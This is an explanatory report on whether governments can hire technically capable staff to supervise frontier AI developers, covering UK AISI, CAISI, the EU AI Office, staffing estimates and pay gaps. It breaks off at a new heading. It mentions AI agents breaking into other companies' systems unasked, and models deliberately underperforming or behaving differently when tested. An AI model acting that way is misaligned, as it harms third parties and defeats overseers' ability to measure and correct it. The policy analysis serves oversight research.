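# Whether governments can staff technically competent supervisors of frontier AI developers

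## The public bodies that supervise AI developers and the doubt about their staff

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. These models increasingly run as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through long tasks with little human supervision. Governments worry that people will use the models to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. They also worry that the models will do harmful things nobody asked for, which has already happened. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, as the Hindustan Times recounted in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

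Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to examine what frontier AI developers build. A supervisor is a public official or body that checks a developer's models, records and risk management on the public's behalf, whether or not it can issue orders. Few people have the skills for this work, and frontier developers compete for them and pay far more. So people continue to doubt whether a government can hire and keep staff who understand a frontier model well enough to supervise the company that made it.

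### Testing a model, auditing a company, enforcing a rule

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To learn whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, an evaluator might give it a piece of software with a known flaw and the tools a human attacker would have, ask it to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, and count its successes over many attempts. The count alone can mislead. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it made the right booking, but an evaluator who reads every step may find that it made a serious mistake on the way. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also uses its internals,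 such as the numerical weights that training produces.

An auditor examines the company by reading its safety policy, requesting records and interviewing staff. The aim is to find out whether the company did what it had promised, including whether it ran the tests before or after the release, who saw the bad results and who signed off. Audits matter because developers currently assess much of their own work. Developers told a committee of British MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

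Enforcement is the use of legal power to force a company to do something, such as hand over a document, fix a fault, withdraw a product or pay a fine. It requires a statute. Evaluation and audit require only access, which a company can grant by agreement, so a public body can be excellent at testing and still have no way to act on a bad result. In older industries, a single agency often does most of the testing, auditing and enforcement. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press has used as a comparison, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes safety standards. Neither the UK nor the US has a body that does as much for frontier models. The EU has one that comes closer in its legal powers.

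### What the three public bodies may demand

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but government releases of October 2026 name other departments alongside the institute, so its parent department may have changed. According to the website, the institute's tasks include testing leading models before their public release and working with the companies on safety and security, and it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Developers give this access voluntarily. The MPs' committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, and a developer that withheld its next model would break no duty to the institute. Ministers have since promised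 the institute more money, £120 million according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the funding does not itself give it a right to see models.

On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, that the government would explore AI measures in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the digital defences of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government tabled an amendment a week later, and commentators have read it very differently. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, a writer at the company HelmGuard, describes a power to gather information after an incident that arises from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with companies reporting near misses only voluntarily. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI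 firms*, describes a much broader power, with wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and apply sanctions if they refuse. She reasons that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so fall under the bill.

Miller's reading is closer to the purpose reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which is to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. But much may depend on the consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) still to come. On either reading, nobody could use the power at the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming".

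For now, British ministers rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The MPs' committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with legal powers to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. UK AISI would continue to supply technical evidence, so both bodies would need technically literate staff.

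The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By autumn 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its website now uses the initials CAISSI, but this report keeps the older form. CAISI is a research unit in the Department of Commerce that reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it has separate teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of agents. Leading companies let it evaluate their most capable models before deployment "on a voluntary basis", so a company can decline.

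CAISI gained no power to compel AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with "independent auditors", but by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

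The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, is the only one of the three bodies that can compel developers to act. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task, and its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that developers must notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on how much computing power the training uses. They must also report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also submit a framework for identifying and reducing risks, and a report on each model with its test results and the safeguards adopted. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI,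 Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

The AI Office can require documents and information without waiting for these papers, and it can run its own evaluations of a model. If it finds a breach, it can require the developer to fix it, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines. Since amendments in 2026, it also supervises products built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. However, developers do not need the office's approval before they release a model. The Code lets them choose the tests and safeguards they consider "appropriate" and requires them to justify the choice, so part of the office's job is to judge whether the justification is sound. If a company physically refuses to cooperate, the Commission needs national authorities to act on site.

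### Private auditors

Private auditors, as well as governments, check frontier developers. They are non-government organisations, commercial or non-profit, that evaluate models or review a developer's risk management. Some are non-profit research groups, such as METR, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a leading evaluation organisation and which concentrates almost entirely on the risks of agents. Others are commercial firms that developers hire to test their models. A third group works more like accountants, checking a company's claims about its own testing and controls. The British government calls this young industry "AI verification" and has promised to support it. All private auditors depend on developers for access, and the Associated Press notes that the big AI companies can limit that access and dispense with outside evaluations.

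### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about public supervision can grant everything above, including the AI Office's powers, because the doubt is about the people who would do the work. It can be put as five premises:

1. Supervising a frontier developer takes people who could work at a frontier developer.
2. Governments cannot pay such people anything near the market rate.
3. So governments cannot hire or keep enough of them.
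4. Private auditors can.
5. What public staff have instead, which is security clearances and permanence, does not make up the difference.

The sceptic concludes that public supervisors will understand less than both the companies they supervise and the private auditors, and that a government that wants frontier models checked properly should leave the technical work to the auditors.

Premise 1 requires supervisors to have technical depth, meaning the skill to design, run and interpret tests on frontier models as well as the developer's own researchers can. The rest of the argument relies on this standard. The premise reads most naturally as a claim about evaluation. A lawyer who drafts a demand for documents does not need to know how to train a model, though somebody in the office has to know which documents to ask for and whether the answer makes sense. A good deal therefore depends on whether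 the sceptic means every supervisor, a core group or only those who run tests.

Premise 2 is a claim about pay, which varies among public bodies as well as between the public and private sectors. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for senior technical roles and find that the AI Office pays the least, then UK AISI, then METR, and that the leading AI companies pay the most. A government can therefore lose a candidate to a developer, a non-profit or another government.

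Premise 3 begins with "so", but it follows from the first two premises only if pay decides where people with these skills work. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reporting on the AI Office in which the obstacles include slow recruitment, internal administrative requirements and pressure to balance staff across member states. If these obstacles keep posts empty, premise 3 could be true even in a government that paid well, and refuting premise 2 would not be sufficient to answer the sceptic. Premise 3 also doesn't specify how many staff count as "enough", and hiring people is a different problem from keeping them.

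Premise 4 compares private auditors with governments. Private auditors may also lose people to frontier developers, but the sceptic needs only that they do clearly better than governments. Gardhouse and colleagues make such a comparison between METR's staff, who cover one family of risks, and an office that has to cover all of them. The premise concerns only whom the auditors can employ, not what a developer will let those people see.

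Premise 5 is meant to rule out the obvious reply that public staff have advantages a private auditor cannot buy. A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. An evaluator who holds one can, in principle, compare what a model reveals about weapons or cyberattacks with what the state knows but does not publish. UK AISI and CAISI both have national security ties. UK AISI's interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and CAISI describes close partnerships with the national security community. A public official in a permanent post can also follow the same company for years, and the company cannot end the official's contract. The sceptic may answer that public staff often lack these advantages in practice, or that the advantages are worth less than the missing skill. The first claim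 needs evidence about how governments employ and vet their evaluators, and the second needs evidence about how much classified knowledge or long experience with a company helps an evaluator who cannot run the tests as well as the developer can.

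## What technical competence a supervisor needs, and how many people

The sceptic's first premise is that supervising a frontier developer takes people who could work at one. But supervision is several jobs, and the premise is far more plausible for some of them than for others. A supervisor needs four abilities:

- building and running evaluations, which includes working out whether a failure is the model's fault or the test's;
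- reading a developer's evidence and finding its flaws;
- directing and checking outside auditors;
- deciding whether a developer has met a rule, and defending the decision to a court or a minister.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and treats checking the auditors as a further task. It also lists the skills for each type of AI audit. The list includes machine-learning engineers for standard benchmarks, machine-learning and subject experts for tests that try to draw out dangerous behaviour, security professionals for a developer's defences, and compliance auditors for its governance, but not people who have trained a frontier model.

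A supervisor comes closest to needing someone who could train a frontier model when it builds evaluations. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide an ability. To find out what a model would do without the refusals, an evaluator may have to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. If the model still fails, the evaluator must work out whether it lacks the ability or the fine-tuning went wrong. That takes experience of training models, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier developer's. Frontier developers employ evaluators too, so a supervisor that builds and runs evaluations needs engineers who could also get jobs there, even if they couldn't train a frontier model.

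Deciding whether a developer has met a rule is largely a lawyer's job. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40 per cent in the AI Act's risk categories. Engineering skill would not settle those cases. But an official who doesn't know what other developers are doing can't check a developer's claim, under the EU's Code of Practice, that a safeguard matches the "state of the art".

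### Understanding a field without practising it

All the abilities except building and running evaluations involve judging other people's work. Sociologists of science have long argued about whether someone can do that without being able to do the work themselves. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguished three levels of expertise by considering their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who begins studying a group of scientists has no expertise in their field. With time, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough "to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the science itself. A review of their later book in American Scientist described interactional experts as able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

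Harry Collins used himself as his main example. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of his argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, who was about to build four-kilometre detectors based on a 40-metre prototype. Barish said that the prototype had already reduced noise to the required level and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling", which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Collins asked whether power recycling could add noise that was absent from the prototype's data. "Of course", Barish answered, though he thought such noise could be dealt with through hard work and did not threaten the project.

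An official who reviews a developer's safety case has to ask this kind of question, such as whether the developer tested the model in the form in which it will release it, with the same tools and safeguards. Collins could ask because he had listened to physicists for years and had help from a disaffected LIGO scientist, whose case he was presenting.

Collins's performance is limited evidence. Collins and Evans propose, as what they call a bold conjecture, that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins passed such a test as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field, but the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove clues from his style. He also concluded that his expertise did not entitle him to overrule Barish, who would have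 to take responsibility for the machine.

Collins thought that interactional expertise might matter more when a science affects the public. Scientists tend to discount uncertainties they have decided to live with, and an informed outsider can point those uncertainties out to whoever has to make the political decision. A supervisor of AI developers is such an outsider. It only has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for what the developer wants to do, not whether the developer's theory of its model is right.

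Officials can't pick up interactional expertise by reading, however. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science gives people the feeling of understanding it when they don't. To judge someone's expertise, they would ask how long the person has spent talking with the specialists and whether the person can tell which papers the specialists take seriously. They also suggest that the expertise decays without contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, a supervisor with no evaluators on its staff has a problem, because its officials could learn only from private auditors and the developers themselves.

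In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans also draw on a case in Cumbria. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the fells, government scientists took little notice of the local sheep farmers, who knew a great deal about how sheep graze and where rainwater runs. Collins and Evans argue that to combine two bodies of expertise, only one side has to be able to discuss the other's subject, but only that side can then take responsibility for the combination. In a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, for example, government chemists know about the weapons and the developer knows about the model. If only the developer's staff can follow both, the developer will decide what the combined result means.

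### The intelligent customer

In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it commissions. The company must know when it needs outside work, specify the work, set a suitable standard, supervise the contractor, and review the result before accepting it.

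On this definition the company does not have to be able to do the work itself, but it must keep what ONR calls a core safety capability, meaning enough knowledge and staff inside the organisation to control safety at all times. ONR prefers these staff to be direct employees, but accepts people on loan from a parent company and contractors who train and work under the operator's own arrangements. It insists on the core because, it says, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to events at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactor projects, to the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and to the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

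The guide is about operators, who must understand their own plant. A supervisor of AI developers has no plant, but the idea carries over when it buys evaluations, as the EU AI Office already does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the office's call for tenders for technical assistance includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. To buy intelligently, the office needs somebody who can specify how many attempts the contractor should make at each task, which tools the model should have and what records the contractor must keep, and who can tell on delivery whether the contractor did all this. A person who has run a few evaluations could write the specification. Checking the delivery mostly requires interactional expertise.

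### What an official can find in a weak test

Suppose a developer sends a supervisor a report on whether its new model can write working attacks on software. The model failed all five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. The official who reads the report knows some statistics but has never trained a model.

The official can see that five attempts are too few. If the model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five times in a row with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the test would miss the ability more often than not. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five failures rule out only success rates above 45 per cent. A success rate of one in ten still matters if an attacker can keep trying, because the chance of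 at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent.

The developer might reply that fifty failures in fifty attempts rule out any success rate above about 6 per cent. That is correct only if the tasks are equally hard. If the model succeeds one time in five at one task and never at the other nine, all fifty attempts will still fail a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The official can therefore insist on more attempts at each task and specify the number. Ruling out a success rate of 10 per cent takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299.

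Now suppose the developer makes 300 attempts at each task and all 3,000 fail. The same formula puts the model's success rate on any one task below 1 per cent, but only in this particular set-up. Perhaps the program that connects the model to the command line cuts off long outputs, and the line that reveals the software's flaw always comes after the cut. The model would then fail every time, however many attempts the developer made. The official's upper limit on the success rate would keep falling with more attempts, even if an attacker with a better program succeeded half the time.

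An experienced evaluator would expect faults like this, check the logs, notice that the model keeps requesting text it never receives, then fix the program and rerun the test. The official can ask for the logs too, and might spot the same pattern after a year or so of working beside evaluators. Hidden ability is harder to detect. If a model is deliberately underperforming, its logs may look like those of a model that lacks the ability, and finding out would take someone who can fine-tune the model or run white-box tests on it. The supervisor needs technical depth for this, and statistics and good questions can't replace it.

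### Hundreds of staff, as a first estimate

Stein and colleagues tried to estimate how many people a public body would need from the experience of other industries. They rated nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, on factors such as the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking companies' claims, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market. Public bodies do more of the auditing themselves, with more staff, where these factors are high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity.

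The paper then scaled the staff of seven of the American regimes to the size of the AI industry. It divided the number of public staff who audit by each regulated industry's annual revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, its figure for American generative AI revenue in 2024. For aviation, it started with the 5,140 people in the Federal Aviation Administration's flight standards service. It assigned a third of them to inspection and similar activities and subtracted a fifth of that third for enforcement, which left 1,370. Adding 452 people from aircraft certification brought the total to 1,822. Dividing by the industry's revenue of $63 billion gives 28.9 staff per billion, or about 720 for an industry of $25 billion. The four largest results from this calculation are as follows.

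| Regime | Public staff who audit | Revenue ($bn) | Staff per $bn | Staff at $25bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 0.36 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.9 | 723 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 0.81 | 13.6 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.6 | 6.5 | 163 |

The other three, which cover securities ratings, radio devices and company accounts, are each below 30, and companies and private auditors do most of the work in those areas. Stein and colleagues conclude that if advanced AI remains risky and concentrated in a few companies, a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff.

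They call this "only a first, simplistic estimate", and it should be read as one. The nuclear row is the weakest. They print 66.67 staff per billion, which would give about 1,670 people, but their own inputs give 100. That row also uses revenue from the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while the aviation row uses aircraft sales, so the two rates aren't comparable. Without the nuclear row, the range is 163 to 723. Many of the staff numbers also rest on guesses, such as dividing an office's employees equally among its listed tasks.

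Revenue is an odd basis for estimating how many people a supervisor needs, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's size need not track the demand for audits. If American AI revenue rose to $100 billion, applying aviation's ratio of staff to revenue would give nearly 2,900 people, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

The number of models and tests is a better basis for estimating staff. In the same paper, eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated what it would take to audit one model within the next few years if the risks proved serious. They put each of four demanding types of test at 10 to 100 people for a month: attempts by weapons experts to get dangerous help from the model, attempts to draw out hidden abilities with full access, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on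 society. Judging the results of all the model tests would take another 3 to 20 people for a month. Added up crudely, that makes 43 to 420 person-months per model. A supervisor that examined ten models a year would need between 36 and 350 people, a range that overlaps with the estimate from other industries but extends much lower.

By the experts' figures, running the tests accounts for more than nine-tenths of the labour and judging them for the rest. A supervisor that does all its own testing therefore needs technical depth in most of its staff, while one that mainly judges tests run by developers and auditors needs it only in a small core. Stein and colleagues classify 70 to 90 per cent of the auditing staff in aviation and medical devices as technical, but by this they mean specialists as opposed to support staff, whether or not those specialists could build the product.

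### AI agents as substitutes for staff

Some readers may think these numbers are too high because AI agents will soon do the testing. Events in 2026 partly support this. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, they showed much of the skill that a cyber evaluation is designed to measure, and an agent with that skill can presumably write and run many of the tests. In the example above, going from 5 attempts per task to 300 takes computing time but hardly any staff time. An agent could also read all 3,000 logs, which no official would do.

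But nobody had asked the agents to carry out those break-ins, so somebody has to check what an agent did as well as what it reported. An agent that finds no fault in a developer's evidence may have made a serious mistake along the way, like the flight-booking agent in Sayash Kapoor's example. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act's rules on human oversight for assuming that people can follow an agent's actions as they happen and can stop or reverse them. Those rules are for companies that make or use high-risk AI systems, but a supervisor that handed its testing to agents would have the same problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that the products now on sale for controlling agents can restrict what an agent may do, but don't settle who has authority over a particular action it proposes. A supervisor's agent might propose clearing a model for release, and an official would have to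 answer for that decision.

The most capable agents a supervisor could use come from the developers it supervises. A developer decides what its agents refuse to do, can change them between audits, and might learn from the supervisor's requests what the supervisor suspects. An agent may also share the faults of the model it is examining if the same company trained both. A supervisor can reduce this dependence by using a rival company's agent or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though open-weight models are usually less capable.

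A supervisor can also measure how well an agent finds flaws. The supervisor could plant 40 known faults in old test reports, such as too few attempts or a truncated output, and count how many the agent finds. If the agent finds 36, its true detection rate for faults like these is probably between 76 and 97 per cent. This result is weak evidence of how well the agent finds faults that nobody thought to plant, so the people who choose the faults have to know how evaluations go wrong. They learn that by running evaluations and reading logs. If Collins and Evans are right that expertise decays, a supervisor that left all of this work to agents would gradually lose the staff who could check them.

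## The pay gap between government and AI companies

The sceptic's second premise is that governments cannot pay people with technical depth anything near the market rate. The table gives the base salaries that Gardhouse and colleagues compare, in US dollars and excluding shares. The last column shows the top of the AI companies' main range divided by the top of each employer's range.

| Employer | Base salary, senior technical roles | Companies' top ÷ this employer's top |
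|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | 3.9 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | 2.4 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | 1.2 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, some roles above $724,000 | 1 |

Against the roles that pay more than $724,000, the ratio is at least 4.1 for UK AISI and 6.6 for the AI Office.

### How far to trust the salaries

The company figures are the least reliable, because they come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and the people who do so aren't a random sample. They cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. METR's ratio of 1.2 is probably too low, because the table compares an American organisation's pay with European salaries.

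The $175,000 figure for UK AISI's top salary looks slightly out of date. The salary is £145,000, which equals $175,000 only at $1.21 to the pound. At the autumn 2026 rate of about $1.30, it is $189,000, which lowers the pay ratio from 2.4 to 2.2.

The AI Office's salary range leaves out allowances. Commission staff who move to Brussels from another country usually receive an expatriation allowance of 16 per cent of basic salary, and they pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. The allowance alone would raise the top of the range to about $126,000 and lower the ratio from 3.9 to 3.3.

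Living costs explain some of the pay difference between the two public bodies, since London is more expensive than Brussels, especially for housing, but they don't explain the gap with the companies. UK AISI's staff in London pay the same rents as OpenAI's staff there, and prices in Brussels would have to be about a quarter of those in the companies' cities for $109,000 to buy as much as $422,000.

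### Shares

Frontier developers also give their staff shares, or rights to shares, usually released over several years. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from the company's filed accounts that the London subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year. It spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share awards, or about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person.

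UK AISI, in the same city, offers its most senior researchers £145,000. In these accounts, OpenAI's average salary is 5.5 times as much, and its average total cost per employee is 16 times as much. The salary ratio is more than double the one in the table, so the self-reported salaries may be too low, at least for OpenAI.

The average doesn't describe a typical researcher, however. As Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* points out, the London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, who probably earn much less than the researchers, so the researchers' average would be above £794,000. But the £87.3 million may include bonuses and payroll taxes, in which case the salary in an offer letter would be lower. Xataka also gives a company-wide average of $1.5 million in shares per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees.

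Anthropic's figures are more recent. Its staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees between July and September 2026, including roughly $1.1 billion in share awards. At that rate, each employee would cost about $830,000 a year in shares and $460,000 in other costs, including salary, bonuses, benefits and the employer's social contributions. The calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter, so the true cost per person was somewhat higher if Anthropic was still growing.

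These are accounting charges, and staff can end up with far more. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values the company's outstanding share options and stock units at $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. It uses a price of $83 a share, shortly before stock market trading took the price above $100. Subtracting the average of $2.91 a share that staff must pay to exercise their options lowers the figure to about $42.9 million. The per-employee average is a poor guide to what a recent recruit holds, because early employees hold far more and former employees may own some of the options.

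Employee shares can make it harder or easier for governments to recruit from AI companies. A researcher who leaves a developer gives up any shares the company has not yet released, which is a strong reason to stay. But *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion, and someone who has already made several million dollars can afford to work for £145,000. Anthropic's listing should increase the number of such people. A supervisor that hired them would have to ensure they sold their remaining shares or kept away from their old employer's models.

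### The rules that set public pay

Public bodies usually fix pay by grade, and grades don't follow the market for any one occupation. UK AISI partly gets round this by paying researchers a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is part of ordinary salary and staff can spend it however they like. In 2025 UK AISI advertised £145,000 in total at level 7, its highest, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. It has since changed the split twice, first in AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* and then in AISI's *Misuse Red Team*.

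| Advertisement | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |
| June 2026 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |
| September 2026 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Each time the base salary rose, the allowance fell by the same amount, so civil service pay rises add nothing to a new recruit's total salary. They add a little to the pension, because the institute contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary only. The £5,835 rise in the base since 2025 adds about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. OpenAI's cost per employee in London, meanwhile, rose by 109 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Xataka.

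The allowance still makes a large difference. Without it, a level 7 researcher would earn £74,605 (about $97,000), less than the top of the AI Office's range. The institute doesn't reserve it for researchers. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists the same pay scale for a post that doesn't require a machine-learning researcher.

Few recruits start at £145,000. In its June 2026 advertisement, the institute expected to hire at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, and at level 5 only for exceptional candidates. At $1.30 to the pound, £95,000 is about $124,000, just below the range Gardhouse and colleagues give for senior roles. The advertisement was for a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Applicants for the research scientist posts needed hands-on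 experience with large language models, such as fine-tuning them or auditing them with black-box or white-box methods, which is close to the technical depth a supervisor needs to identify a model that deliberately underperforms.

Most US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a national scale of grades, and by law their salaries cannot exceed a fixed level of the separate scale for senior political appointees. That level was $195,200 in 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own pay bands, each covering several grades, so its managers have more room to start a recruit on a higher salary, but the cap still applies. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, lists a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI.

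Federal law allows some exceptions. An agency can pay a recruitment bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary for each year of agreed service, up to four years, which would bring CAISI's top offer to about $244,000 a year. With approval, it can also pay up to the salary of a cabinet secretary, $250,600 in 2025, for a post it considers critical. Both are well below the top of the companies' range in Europe, and American companies probably pay more. According to Xataka, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that one Silicon Valley software engineer costs as much as three or four equally good ones in Europe. CAISI's post was in Washington or San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Excluding shares, Anthropic's cost per employee is $460,000, which is 2.4 times CAISI's top salary, though it includes benefits and taxes that the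 salary doesn't.

Pay at the European Commission depends on the type of contract and the grade. The AI Office has recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who have fixed-term contracts and a separate pay scale from permanent officials. Graduates are in the highest of the scale's four groups. The scale takes little account of occupation. Gardhouse and colleagues give the same range, $52,000 to $109,000, for the office's engineers as for its policy and legal staff. The office has no equivalent of the British allowance to raise engineers' pay above the scale.

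Britain, at least, could afford to match OpenAI's salaries, so the sceptic's "cannot" is too strong. Paying 100 evaluators OpenAI's average London salary, without shares, would cost £79 million a year, against £14.5 million at UK AISI's top rate. The £120 million that ministers have promised the institute would cover the higher bill for about eighteen months. A rich government could find that much every year, but it would have to explain to its other scientists and to voters why it paid one group of officials several times as much as the Prime Minister. Whatever the reason, none of the three public bodies pays near the market rate, and in that sense premise 2 is true of them all.

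### Who will work for a public salary

Governments have long employed people below the market rate. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the top salary at UK AISI is $101,000 for legal staff and $74,000 for policy staff, while such roles in the companies' European offices pay roughly $199,000 to $290,000. At the top of the ranges, the companies pay 2.9 times as much for lawyers and 3.9 times as much for policy staff, compared with 2.4 times as much for engineers. Yet the sceptic doesn't claim that governments can't hire lawyers. Part of the difference is that lawyers are plentiful and only a few could get a job at OpenAI, whereas people who can build frontier evaluations are scarce and most probably could.

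The number of qualified people who would accept a public salary therefore matters more than the average pay gap. Suppose someone could earn *w* at a developer and *g* in government, and values the other attractions of the public job at *v* a year. That person will take the public job if *g* + *v* is at least *w*. Premise 2 is that *w* − *g* is large. Premise 3 follows only if very few qualified people have a *v* at least that large.

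If 3,000 people in the world could do an evaluator's work and one in fifty would accept public pay, governments could hire 60 of them. If one in ten would, they could hire 300. By Stein and colleagues' estimates, a supervisor that examines ten models a year needs 36 to 350 people, so 60 might be too few for even one supervisor, while 300 might be enough. In practice, several governments and the non-profit auditors are recruiting from the same group.

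UK AISI advertises several things that could make *v* large, including a say in how governments deal with AI, plenty of computing power and freedom from "product pressure". It also offers access to several developers' models before release, and to reasoning traces (the written steps a model works through before it answers) from more than one company. A researcher at OpenAI would not normally see Anthropic's traces. Some people do take the pay cut, since the institute's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. But this comes from recruitment advertising, which doesn't give their number or seniority. The share of job offers that candidates accept, and what those who refuse go on to earn, would be much better evidence.

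The institute also lets staff publish, and there is evidence that scientists will accept lower salaries in return. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. Employers that let their scientists publish offered salaries roughly a quarter lower. Because the offers went to the same people, the difference isn't simply due to weaker candidates going to those employers. A discount of a quarter would cover only a small part of the gap in the table, though publication is just one of the attractions. CAISI may have given up this attraction when it stopped publishing its research.

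The pay gap also grows with ability. According to Xataka, pay for the leading researchers has risen by 50 per cent since 2022 and in a few cases exceeds $10 million a year, while UK AISI's scale stops at £145,000 for everyone. A very good researcher must therefore value the public job far more than a competent one would to accept it, so UK AISI is likely to lose a larger share of its best candidates than of its average ones. This matters most for detecting hidden abilities in models, the part of evaluation that needs the most technical depth.

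### What happened when governments paid more

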